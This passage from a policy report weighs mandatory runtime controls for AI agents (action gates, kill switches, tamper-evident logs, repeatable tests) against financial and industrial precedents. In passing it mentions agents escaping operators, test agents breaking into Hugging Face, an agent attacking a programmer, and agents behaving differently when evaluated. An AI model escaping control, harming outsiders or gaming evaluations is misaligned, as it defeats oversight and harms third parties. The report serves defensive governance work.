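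Suspending one account would be enough for a faulty invoice agent. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that if an agent has escaped without its operator's knowledge, several organisations may need to work together on a combination of broader measures.

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) calls cutting the electricity "at best a weak backstop". It concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully do so quickly. Officials might also not know where the agent was running, and on-site backup power kept data centres going in two recent events that cut them off from the grid. A mandate should therefore concentrate on software and network controls that work before anyone needs to consider cutting the power.

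### Records that nobody can alter unnoticed

Ordinary logs are unreliable evidence if the agent or its operator can edit them. In a tamper-evident log, any later change leaves a trace. One method gives each entry a code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code, so that changing an old entry makes the later codes wrong. An outside party needs to hold a copy of the latest code, because otherwise the operator could change an entry and recalculate all the codes that follow.

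The log should record the agent's actions rather than rely on its own account of them. Hossain and colleagues use a separate recorder that captures the agent's tool calls and their effects. Kaptein and colleagues would also record the gate's decision and the version of the rules in force. If the invoice agent paid a fraudster, an investigator could then tell whether the gate had failed to apply a rule or the company had never written one.

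The log should also identify the agent and the person or company it acts for. Otherwise a victim may not be able to find out who is responsible, as happened in the OpenClaw case.

These records create a privacy problem because they may contain the same confidential data that the gate protects. Kaptein and colleagues suggest keeping the decisions available for audits and restricting access to the underlying content. An inspector could then check, without reading the invoices, that the gate had held every payment above €5,000.

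### A named person who can act

A warning is useful only if it reaches someone who can stop the agent and knows when to do so. OpenAI's early alerts did not reach such a person. A mandate should require companies to name the person who decides and a deputy for nights and holidays, and to write down which events require a pause.

Current proposals often do not specify what properties a mandated control would need. Frazier (2026) argues in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains unclear who would use an AI kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified.

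The person with authority to stop an agent also needs enough independence to use that authority. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) observes that users have to pursue their own goals with an agent while judging whether its actions are safe. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approvals may reflect pressure to deliver work more than trust in the agent. An engineer with a deadline that evening has a reason to let the agent continue. For high-stakes work, someone who is not responsible for meeting the deadline should be able to stop the agent.

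The person a company names may not control every switch, because another company may run the underlying model. The two companies could exchange emergency contacts when they sign a contract.

### A test that an inspector can repeat

Without a test, an inspector can check only whether a company has documents describing its controls. The following tests, run on a copy of the system with a dummy bank account, would give direct evidence of whether the invoice agent's controls work.

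| Property | Failure it prevents | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement outside the model | The model ignores an instruction | Remove the spending rule from the prompt and check that the gate still holds a €6,000 payment |
| Least privilege | The agent uses access it never needed | Use the agent's credentials to try to change a supplier's bank details |
| A check before the action | The company discovers a loss after the money has gone | Confirm that the bank receives nothing until the gate allows the payment |
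| Rules over the whole path | Permitted steps add up to a forbidden result | Have the agent open a dummy confidential file and then propose an email to an outsider |
| Safe default | The agent continues without its control | Switch off the gate and confirm that payments stop |
| Safe state | A restart repeats or loses work | Stop the agent halfway through a batch, restart it and look for duplicate payments |
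| Tamper-evident records | Someone hides a mistake | Change an old entry in a copy of the log and see whether the system detects it |
| Named person | An alert reaches nobody who can act | Send a test alert at three in the morning and time the response |

Controls are easier to test when they are deterministic, which means that the same inputs always give the same result. Kaptein and colleagues want every policy function to work this way. An inspector could then check a recorded decision by running it again.

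Controls that use AI may give different results for the same input. Yan had the AI classifier sort 20 tools ten times each. It labeled the ten clear cases consistently, but gave five of the ten difficult ones different action labels on different runs. An inspector who tested each difficult case only once could therefore pass a control that would fail if the same test were repeated.

The law would need to specify a success rate for such controls and enough trials to measure it. Suppose it required a gate to catch at least 95% of harmful actions. A gate that caught exactly 95% would have a 36% chance of catching all of the first 20 test cases (0.95²⁰). An inspector would need 59 catches in a row to be 95% confident that the gate met the standard, because a gate that caught 95% or fewer would do that less than 5% of the time. This assumes the cases are independent and resemble the actions the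 agent will take in practice.

The company would also have to repeat the tests after any significant change to the model, its tools or its permissions. For example, if the manufacturer gave its invoice agent access to a second bank, the earlier tests would not show whether the gate covered the new connection.

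## Which agents should a mandate cover?

Runtime controls and repeated tests cost money, so lawmakers have to decide which agents need them. They do this by choosing a trigger, a fact about a system or company that makes the requirement apply. The five main candidates are the size of the model or the company behind it, the model's capabilities, how independently the operator lets the agent work, the field it works in, and the actions the agent can take. The Institute for Law & AI argues that a threshold should be clear, measurable and verifiable, and correlate with the problem the policy is meant to address.

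Three cases show how differently the triggers work:

- An AI company tests an unreleased frontier model's hacking skills in a sandbox, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face break-in.
- The manufacturer's invoice agent runs on a small model that the company downloaded to its own server, and can send up to €50,000 a day.
- A chatbot built on a frontier model drafts emails and reports. It has no tools, so nothing happens until a person uses the text.

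A good trigger would cover the first two. The tested agents could damage other companies' systems if they escaped, and the invoice agent could lose money that can't be recovered. The chatbot may give bad or dangerous advice, which other rules can address, but an action gate would have nothing to stop.

### Training compute and revenue

A regulator can estimate training compute from a developer's records before anyone uses the model. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives two conditions for a compute threshold to work: advanced models must need large, monitored computing clusters, and models below the threshold must not be dangerous. The first condition could fail if developers train one model across many small clusters. The second may hold for catastrophes, but it fails for ordinary financial harm, because a small model can misdirect €50,000 as easily as a large one.

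Developers can also get more capability from less training, for example by fine-tuning an existing model or letting a model do more computing each time it answers (Ansari, *Beyond Training*, 2026). A capability that needs 10²⁶ operations of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴, a tenth of the EU's threshold, in a model that makes repeated attempts. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) explains that the EU's total probably includes fine-tuning before release, but it leaves out computing done when people use the model.

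Compute thresholds become outdated quickly. Maldonado notes in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that no model on the market had passed 10²⁶ operations when the US government adopted that threshold in 2023. Grok 3 became the first to pass it in February 2025, and the research group Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The threshold will therefore cover many models that are no longer exceptional. Developers can also stay below it by training smaller models to imitate larger ones.

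Revenue is easier to check and goes out of date more slowly. A developer might try to avoid a revenue test by moving its AI business into a subsidiary, but the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* shows that California counts affiliates' revenue too. The bigger weakness is that a company's revenue is a poor guide to what its agents do.

Experts disagree about whether to set thresholds by developer or by training compute. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that frontier rules should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), Newsom's experts warned that developer-level thresholds could miss important companies and thought training compute might be the most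 attractive option. Both measures are poorly suited to runtime controls because they cover the chatbot but miss the invoice agent.

### Measured capability

A capability trigger would use test results, such as whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. These results indicate danger more directly than training compute does, but they depend on how the model is tested. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) point out in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that the same model can have a very different profile when given new tools. A developer could therefore get a low score by testing a model without the tools its customers will add.

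A fixed score may also need replacing, as Anthropic's first autonomy threshold did. Maldonado wants the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to maintain a definition that changes with the technology. The EU's definition stays current because it compares models with the most advanced ones, but a model could fall behind its competitors without becoming less dangerous.

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the European Commission could designate ESM3, a protein-design model, as posing systemic risk, although its developer used only 10²⁴ operations to train it. Designation can catch unusual models that a general threshold misses, but officials have to assess each one.

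In the laboratory case, the developer runs the risky test to find out what the model can do, so a duty triggered when the result crosses a capability threshold would begin too late. The law would have to rely on results from an earlier version or a previous model. A capability trigger would also cover the chatbot, because it uses a frontier model, and would probably miss the small model that makes payments.

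### What an agent can do and what it may do

An agent's autonomy is partly a design choice. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. An agent that has only a calculator might run all day unsupervised, while one with many powerful tools might ask before using any of them. The calculator agent has more autonomy, even though it can do much less.

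Evidence from early 2026 suggests that people were giving agents less freedom than the agents could handle. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. In Claude Code, only about one turn in a thousand lasted longer than 42 minutes. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first measures how long a person would take and the second measures how long the agent ran.

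Scales of automation are much older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment and cites the levels of driving automation as a scale that can support regulation. Feng and colleagues' scale has five levels, each named after the user's role.

| Level | User's role | What the invoice agent might do |
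|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Look up a purchase order when an employee asks |
| 2 | Collaborator | Share the invoices with an employee, who can take over its work |
| 3 | Consultant | Plan and process the batch, asking the employee about priorities |
| 4 | Approver | Stop only when it is stuck or a payment needs approval |
| 5 | Observer | Pay every bill, while the employee can only read the logs or switch it off |

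Other scales use the same words differently. One in *Defining AI Agents* (2026) names the AI's role instead of the user's, calling the AI a "consultant" at level 2 and a "collaborator" at level 3. A law that referred only to "level 2 agents" would therefore be ambiguous.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think agents should be rated on four scales rather than one: autonomy, efficacy (how much the agent can change its surroundings), complexity of goals and generality of skills. They give a Waymo driverless car 4 out of 5 for autonomy and efficacy but only 2 for generality. ChatGPT-3.5 gets 2 for autonomy and efficacy but 3 for generality. A regulator that looked only at generality would therefore worry more about the chatbot than the car.

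Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score an agent's efficacy by its power and its environment, which can be simulated, mediated by people or physical. An agent with limited power scores 1 in a simulation, 2 when people carry out its suggestions and 3 when it acts on physical objects. A bank transfer doesn't fit these categories well, because no person needs to carry it out and the agent touches no physical object. They call their framework preliminary, and it is better suited to describing agents than to setting a legal threshold.

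### Permitted independence as a trigger

Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body could certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The certificate would apply to one combination of model, tools and environment, and the developer would have to renew it if any of these changed. A tester would find the level by first letting the agent work alone, then adding help in stages until the agent succeeded often enough.

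This test mixes what an agent can do with what it is allowed to do. A clumsy invoice agent might get a low rating because it needs so much help, even if the manufacturer lets it pay bills without asking anyone. An inspector could better learn how much independence an operator allows by checking the agent's settings and logs.

Companies could avoid a mandate based on an agent's independence by adding approvals that nobody takes seriously. If the law covered only level 5, the manufacturer could move its agent to level 4 by having an employee click "approve" on every payment. An agent's independence can also change with how people use it, even if the product stays the same. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code automatically approved all actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%.

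One product can also span several levels. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 widely used agents, including HubSpot's business agents. These required approval by default, but customers could set them to start automatically and work without it. A certificate for the whole product would not show how a particular customer used it.

This trigger should go out of date slowly because it describes people's role rather than the technology. However, autonomy is a poor predictor of harm. Anthropic had Claude rate the risk and autonomy of nearly a million tool calls from 1 to 10. Sending meeting reminders automatically averaged 7.6 for autonomy but only 1.7 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. These ratings are rough, but a trigger based on autonomy alone would cover the reminders before it covered the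 medical records.

An independence trigger would leave out the chatbot but cover the laboratory test, unless the law exempted closed environments. Feng and colleagues suggest that full autonomy may be justified in a sandbox. If lawmakers exempted sandboxes on that basis, the mandate would not apply to the test until the agents escaped.

### Field of use

A field-of-use trigger works like the EU's high-risk classification. A regulator would check the provider's stated purpose, and a provider could try to avoid the rules by keeping that purpose vague.

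The list of fields can also become outdated as agents spread. The EU's list omits paying suppliers and software engineering, so it would normally miss both the invoice agent and the laboratory test. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls Anthropic studied. Yet the list could cover the chatbot if its provider failed to exclude high-risk uses such as ranking job applicants.

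The field an agent works in is more useful for deciding what a control should protect than for deciding which agents a mandate should cover. A rejected job applicant needs a way to challenge a mistake, while a company paying a supplier needs to check the bank details before sending money. Lawmakers could add payments to a list of covered fields, but they would have to keep adding fields as companies found new uses for agents.

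### Kind of action

An action trigger would apply when an agent can do something that is hard to reverse, involves a large sum or affects people outside the company. A regulator would examine the agent's tools and permissions. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) offers a five-level scale for classifying what an agent can do. At the lowest level, the system can only work with material it is given. At level 3 it can read outside sources, at level 4 it can make changes that are easy to undo, and at level 5 it can make changes that are hard to undo, such as payments.

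They treat reversibility as a property of the action, no matter who authorises it. A manager's approval may prevent a mistaken payment but does not make the payment easier to recover. The invoice agent would therefore stay covered even if the manufacturer added an approval step.

Companies could split a €20,000 payment into five payments of €4,000 to stay below a €5,000 limit, so the law should count the total over a day or week. They could also label a final action as a draft, so inspectors should test what a tool does instead of relying on its name. An action trigger would probably go out of date more slowly than a compute threshold, because a bank transfer is just as hard to recover whichever model sends it. Lawmakers would still have to adjust monetary limits for inflation and consider new kinds of tool.

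A mandate that covered only irreversible actions could exempt most agent activity. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the tool calls it studied were irreversible. At 16 seconds per call, a person could review the 80 irreversible calls in every 10,000 in about 21 minutes, while reviewing all 10,000 would take about 44 hours. The true share will vary, because Anthropic's figure covers one company's models, relies on Claude's judgement of which calls were irreversible, and includes a lot of software work.

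Anthropic warns against requiring human approval for every action and recommends focusing on whether people can monitor agents and intervene. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in lighter rules, but studies of reviewer fatigue support its warning. An action trigger is compatible with this advice because it determines which agents need controls without requiring a person to approve each action.

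The laboratory test is harder to cover because its agents officially had no internet access, so a trigger based on permitted actions would not have applied to them. The law would also have to account for what the agents could do if they escaped, which again depends on their capability.

| Trigger | Laboratory test | Invoice agent | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute or revenue | Covered, if the law reaches internal use | Missed | Covered unnecessarily |
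| Measured capability | Covered, but possibly too late | Probably missed | Covered unnecessarily |
| Permitted independence | Covered, unless sandboxes are exempt | Covered if the threshold is low enough | Left out |
| Field of use | Missed | Missed under the EU's list | Usually left out |
| Kind of action | Covered only if the law considers an escape | Covered | Left out |

No single trigger handles all three cases well, but a combination could. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) suggests that thresholds combining compute and test results might work better than either alone. For runtime controls, one rule could cover any agent able to take consequential actions, whatever the size of its model. Another could cover laboratories developing the most capable models whenever a model can run code or use other tools, including in tests. Neither rule would cover the chatbot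 unless its provider let it send the emails it drafts.

### Who should carry the duty?

An agent can involve the model's developer, the agent's provider, the deployer and sometimes an infrastructure company, such as a cloud host or a bank. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that responsibility should be divided according to what each party contributed to the risk, knew, controlled and could have prevented. The company using the AI in a regulated activity would keep the main responsibility, but its suppliers would share some of it.

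| | Model developer | Agent provider | Deployer | Infrastructure company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory test | Contain, monitor and stop the agents | Same company | Same company | Disconnect rented computers in an emergency |
| Invoice agent | Explain the model's known limits | Build the gate, logs and stop function | Set payment limits and name who can stop the agent | Enforce a daily ceiling at the bank |
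| Chatbot | No runtime duty | Install controls before adding tools that act | Check the text before using it | No runtime duty |

In the laboratory case, the developer controls almost everything, so it should carry nearly all of the duty. If the developer rents computers, the cloud company could keep records of large customers and disconnect machines when necessary. Requiring it to read every query would be much harder to justify because, as Ansari notes, monitoring individual queries intrudes on privacy more than monitoring training runs does.

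The developer of the small downloadable model can do much less, because it cannot switch off the manufacturer's copy. Controls built into the model would also be unreliable, since Ansari finds that fine-tuning can remove them. A gate in the payment software would still work even if the manufacturer modified or replaced the model.

The agent's provider and the manufacturer using it need matching duties because neither can control the agent alone. Staufer and colleagues found that four of the 30 agents they surveyed could act autonomously but had no documented way to stop them. Some business platforms only let customers stop all their agents at once. A law requiring the manufacturer to stop a faulty invoice agent would also have to require the provider to supply a switch for that agent.

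Gardhouse and colleagues argue that disclosure by providers does not solve the "many hands" problem, in which responsibility is fragmented because so many parties contribute to an agent. The law could reduce this problem by naming one party to supply each control and one to operate it. For example, the provider would have to build a gate that can hold payments above €5,000, and the manufacturer would have to keep it switched on.

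If the manufacturer built the agent itself from the downloaded model, it would have both duties. A small company might lack the expertise to build a reliable gate, but it could buy one or ask its bank to limit the agent's account.

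## What have mandatory controls done in other industries?

American stockbrokers must check every order that goes to an exchange through them, including orders from software, and reject those that break preset limits. A bank that capped an AI agent's payments would be doing roughly the same thing. The broker rule is the closest precedent for a mandate on AI agents, because trading programs also act on their own and faster than people can watch. But a year after the rule took effect, a broker that was breaking it lost more than $460 million because of one faulty program.

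### The Market Access Rule

The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, in November 2010. The rule applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or let customers trade through their connection (SEC, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*, 2010).

The rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011), requires brokers to have controls that reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also reject orders whose price or size looks wrong or that seem to duplicate earlier ones. They must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", although another registered broker may handle some of the legal checks. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply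 with the rule.

This is close to a non-negotiable requirement, because a broker can't replace the check with better training or monitoring after the trade. But the broker sets its own limits, which only have to be "appropriate", and the controls only have to be "reasonably designed".

### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how SMARS failed. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

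In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when it had filled the customer's order, but Knight moved the counter to another part of the software in 2005 and never retested Power Peg. The new code reused the setting that had switched Power Peg on.

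When the market opened on 1 August, orders with that setting reached the eighth server and started the old function, which no longer had a working stop condition. The router turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares by mistake. It lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions.

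Before the market opened that morning, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error involving Power Peg. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Senior staff noticed the growing positions when trading began, but the technology team tried to find the fault while the router was still running. The team removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

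The Market Access Rule was fully in force by then, and the SEC found that Knight had violated it. Knight checked orders before they reached the router but had no adequate check between the router and the exchanges, where the error arose. The unwanted shares collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked that limit to anything that could block an order. At that morning's average pace, the router would have exceeded the limit in about a second. Knight relied on a monitoring screen that showed positions but not their limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

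Knight's compliance staff concluded in 2011 that the company satisfied the rule. They had mostly listed the controls Knight already had and confirmed that these worked, without asking what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply, without noticing that this was not what the rule required him to certify. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk accidentally used test data in the live market. It fixed that fault but didn't review its other systems.

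The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports that the losses pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy. The fine was less than 3% of the loss, so fear of a fine can't have added much to Knight's own reasons for avoiding such an error. The rule would have been more useful if an inspector had tested the router beforehand. The SEC suggests that Knight might have avoided the episode if a second technician had checked the installation, which would have been a much cheaper remedy.

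### The European rules and their kill switch

The European Union's rules for trading firms are more specific. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) lists the controls a firm must have, and Article 12 requires a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all unexecuted orders. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order, because otherwise it could not cancel only one program's orders.

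Knight was an American broker and the regulation came later, but the case is a useful test of what each control can do.

| Control in the EU regulation | What it does | Would it have helped at Knight? |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Blocks orders outside a set price range | Partly, since some prices moved by more than 10% |
| Maximum order size | Blocks unusually large orders | No, because the average trade was only about 100 shares |
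| Message limit | Caps the number of orders a firm sends | Probably, if Knight had set it low enough |
| Execution throttle | Disables a program after a set number of repeats | Yes, very quickly |
| Real-time alert | Warns staff within five seconds | Only if they knew to disconnect the router |
| Kill functionality | Cancels orders that have not yet led to a trade | Partly, because it cannot reverse completed trades |

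The throttle would have helped most because it works even if no one understands the fault. It stops the program after a fixed number of repeats, and a designated staff member then has to restart it. An invoice agent repeatedly processing the same €400 bill would need a similar control.

The regulation also requires a firm to be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market, and to have a plan for the orders and positions the algorithm leaves behind. The firm must test its systems every year at twice the highest volume of the previous six months. The law fixes the type of control, the speed of the alert and the severity of the test, but lets the firm choose its price and size limits. The AI Kill Switch Act also specifies types of control, but it sets no speed and requires no regular test.

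Even detailed rules leave gaps when a firm lets its staff override a control. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but mistyped the order and created one for $444 billion. The FCA, Britain's financial conduct regulator, found that Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of this. The other $189 billion went to a trading algorithm designed to sell it gradually over the day. The trader had been able to dismiss a pop-up warning without scrolling through all its alerts, and no control rejected the whole order. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. Two British regulators fined Citigroup a total of about £62 million.

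The Citigroup case is better evidence for mandatory controls than the Knight case, because some of the controls worked and the damage was a small fraction of what it could have been. It also supports the studies finding that people approve agents' actions too readily. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, now distinguishes "hard blocks", which stop an order automatically, from "soft blocks", which only warn the trader. *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, a summary by the law firm CMS of guidance from February 2026, reports that ESMA treats hard blocks as mandatory and strongly recommends soft blocks. The guidance was necessary because national authorities had been supervising these controls differently, as ESMA (2026) acknowledges.

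### What the American rule did to the market

When the Market Access Rule was new, some traders expected it to do harm. Markets Media reported that Adam Afshar, who ran an AI-based trading firm, told a conference the rule could create "a two-tier market" in which brokers traded fast and their customers traded slowly.

He was partly right. *Unfiltered market access and liquidity* (Chakrabarty, Jain and colleagues, 2021) studied the rule's final provision, introduced in November 2011. The new checks delayed orders and drove out some strategies that depended on speed. But the delay gave dealers more time to update outdated prices before faster traders could exploit them. Dealers therefore lost less money, and competition made them pass the whole saving on to other traders.

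That result answers one objection to mandatory checks, but it depends on the fact that slowing a fast trader helps the people on the other side of the trade. Slowing most AI agents has no similar benefit. Slowing an invoice agent, for example, mainly delays an invoice. The study also measured trading costs, so it doesn't show how many errors the rule prevented. Under the European guidance, firms should collect statistics on how often their controls are triggered, which could help answer that question. A law on AI agents could require the same statistics from the start.

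Lawyers have complained more about the rule's vagueness than about its cost. *10 Years On, SEC's Market Access Rule Still Lacks Clarity* (Bashur and Eckert, 2021) describes the rule's first decade as "regulation by enforcement", in which firms learned what the rule meant from scattered guidance and about $80 million in fines. The "reasonably designed" standard can still apply after technology changes many times, but a firm may not find out what it requires until after an accident.

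### Do emergency halts cause panic?

In the United States, a market-wide circuit breaker halts trading on every stock exchange for 15 minutes after share prices fall 7%. It did so four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. Because it stops all share trading, it resembles a government shutdown order more than an action gate.

The main worry about circuit breakers is the "magnet effect", in which traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it starts, pushing prices towards the trigger. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) modelled a market with and without a circuit breaker. In the model, the circuit breaker made prices swing more sharply near the trigger and made a halt more likely. Their market data supported these predictions. They conclude that a circuit breaker can leave investors better or worse off overall.

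Other research on March 2020 is more favourable. The World Federation of Exchanges found that traders held back just before the halts, which is the opposite of a magnet effect, and that selling pressure eased afterwards. The federation represents the exchanges that operate circuit breakers, so it has an interest in finding that they work. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* also finds that the halts helped to stabilise the market, although prices became more volatile immediately after it reopened. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy noted, however, that prices appeared to fall faster as they approached the trigger. On three of the four days the loss then stayed near 7%, but on 16 March it later almost doubled.

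Four halts in one month cannot settle the question, because nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without them. But the magnet effect is plausible enough to matter for AI. If businesses expected the government to shut down a widely used model, some might rush a week's payments through their agents beforehand, with less checking than usual. A provider would also need a plan for restarting thousands of agents at once.

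### Emergency stops and safety systems

Factories and chemical plants have had mandatory stops for longer, and their engineers specify how reliable a stop must be. EU machinery law requires an emergency stop on most machines, but exempts those where it wouldn't reduce the risk. Under the international standard ISO 13850, the stop must override the machine's other functions, and releasing the button must not restart the machine. The standard also treats the button as a supplement to guards and other protection, not a replacement. The stop must be reliable enough to have fewer than three dangerous failures per million hours.

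Safety instrumented systems halt refineries and chemical plants when conditions become hazardous, without waiting for a person to act. Feldgoise and colleagues compare AI kill switches to these systems. If the pressure in a reactor rises too high, a sensor detects it and a controller closes a valve to cut off the supply of chemicals. Engineers normally keep these parts separate from the equipment that runs the plant, so that one fault does not disable both. They often choose a valve that a spring closes when the power fails, so that the system defaults to a safe state.

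The standard for process plants, IEC 61511, grades each safety function by the chance that it will fail when needed. A function that has to remove more risk needs a higher grade.

| Safety integrity level | Average chance of failing when needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | Less than 1 in 10 |
| 2 | Less than 1 in 100 |
| 3 | Less than 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | Less than 1 in 10,000 |

A valve that has jammed open looks normal until somebody needs it to close, so the chance of failure depends on how often the plant tests it. For a single component, engineers use the approximation

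chance of failure ≈ λT ÷ 2

where λ is the rate of hidden failures and T is the time between tests. They divide by two because a valve that jams at a random moment stays jammed, on average, for half the interval before a test reveals it. Suppose a valve jams once in 100 years. With a test every year, the chance is 0.01 × 1 ÷ 2, or 0.005, which is good enough for level 2. With a test every five years it is 0.025, which only reaches level 1. The valve is the same in both cases, so a law that required a shutdown switch and no testing would say very little about whether the switch would work.

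Even the lowest grade, level 1, would be hard for an AI monitor to meet. It requires a failure rate below 10%, and Anthropic's checker for Claude Code has a 17% miss rate. The comparison is rough, because most of an agent's unwanted actions do far less harm than a chemical leak. The formula also applies to parts that wear out at random, whereas software tends to fail the same way whenever the same conditions occur. For software, the standards therefore rely mainly on strict rules for how engineers design and test it.

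### What carries over to AI agents

The strongest similarity between Knight's trading software and autonomous agents is speed. Knight's staff could see within minutes that something was wrong, but they couldn't find the cause in 45 minutes. A limit that stops the software before anyone has diagnosed the problem would suit any agent that can repeat a mistake hundreds of times before someone reads the log.

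The rules on who sets the limits also carry over well to AI agents. When a client trades through a European firm's connection, only the firm may change the limits on the client's orders. A firm that uses another company's algorithm must be able to suspend it without that company's consent, according to CMS. Under the same principle, the manufacturer could stop its invoice agent without asking the software company, and the software company could not raise the payment limit on its own.

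Financial rules also specify who is responsible. In Europe, both the trader in charge of an algorithm and an independent risk team must monitor it, and the firm must test whether staff can reach one another outside trading hours. Such a rule would have been useful to OpenAI in June 2026. But signatures provide little assurance unless somebody has tested the controls. At Knight, eight senior employees signed statements supporting the chief executive's certificate, and all of them mistakenly believed that the company complied.

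Some AI agents already fall under these rules. Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* reports that House Democrats have asked the SEC about agents that trade through retail brokers and about their developers' accountability. The Market Access Rule applies to the broker whether a person or an AI agent chose the trade. CMS notes that the EU's AI Act does not class trading as high-risk, so an AI trading agent in Europe faces stricter runtime controls under financial law than under the AI Act.

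### Where the comparison breaks down

Every share order has a price, a quantity and a named security, so a simple program can decide whether it is too large. Payments and purchases have the same form. A blog post about a volunteer programmer or a tip to the police does not, and no numerical limit would have stopped either. The example of finance therefore supports mandatory limits on agents that spend money much more strongly than a general rule for everything an agent might do.

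Trading also has a gateway, because traders can reach an American stock exchange only through a broker or similar member. The SEC knows who those members are. But an agent can reach the internet from a rented server or a laptop, and its operator may be anonymous, as in the OpenClaw case. Lawmakers could use banks as gateways for payments and cloud companies as gateways for rented computers, but an agent that only writes and publishes text may use neither.

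Safe states are also harder to define for general-purpose agents. Engineers know before a plant opens that closing a particular valve will make the reactor safer, and they can design the valve to close by itself. Stopping is less clearly safe for a trading firm, which may be left with billions of dollars in unwanted shares, but the firm can at least list its positions. A general-purpose agent might be halfway through a software update, a negotiation and a hotel booking when it stops, and each would need a different plan.

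Traders can notice controls and work around them, whereas a high-pressure reactor cannot respond to the presence of its safety valve. One known method is to split a large order into pieces that each stay below the limit, which is why European regulators expect checks on the running total, according to Deloitte's *Mind the Gaps*. AI agents may be more like traders than reactors, because they may behave differently during an evaluation. If an agent can tell a test from real work, a good result is weaker evidence than a successful valve test, and testing more often would not fix that.

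## Would liability, disclosure and self-interest be enough?

Knight Capital had every financial reason to prevent the error that nearly bankrupted it, and neither that reason nor a binding rule was enough. Opponents of a mandate can still argue that most companies would do better. If a company must compensate its victims, publish its safety practices and keep its customers, it may choose good controls without a law that names them. The case for a mandate depends on five claims:

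- Agents can harm people who never chose to use them.
- Those who run agents don't bear the full cost of that harm.
- Competition rewards companies with looser controls.
- Compensation comes too late for some harms.
- Workable controls already exist.

### Who gets hurt and who pays

Many agent failures mainly hurt the company that runs the agent. When the invoice agent makes a mistake, the manufacturer loses its own money, so it has a reason to prevent such mistakes even without a law. But the programmer whom the OpenClaw agent attacked had no contract with its operator, and neither Hugging Face nor the Philadelphia police had agreed to take part in a laboratory's tests. None of them could have insisted on better controls. The case for a mandate is therefore stronger for actions that affect outsiders than for agents in general.

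Harm to outsiders would matter less if the company responsible always paid for it. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each year of doing €2 million of damage to other people, and an action gate that costs €10,000 a year would prevent it. The expected damage is €20,000 a year, so the gate is worth its price. But if victims trace the company, prove their case and collect the money only 30% of the time, the company expects to pay only €6,000 a year. It saves €4,000 a year on average by going without the gate.

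Lawmakers could fix this without requiring gates, by making claims easier to win. If victims won more than half the time, the company would choose to buy the gate. This fails when the company can't pay the damages. A start-up with €300,000 in assets can lose no more than that, so its expected cost is at most €3,000 a year even if every victim wins.

### Negligence when nobody chose the action

Under negligence law, people who fail to take reasonable care must compensate those they harm if the harm was foreseeable. Reed and colleagues explain that the foreseeability requirement also limits responsibility for human agents and machines. A court asks which risks the defendant should have foreseen and what precautions they took.

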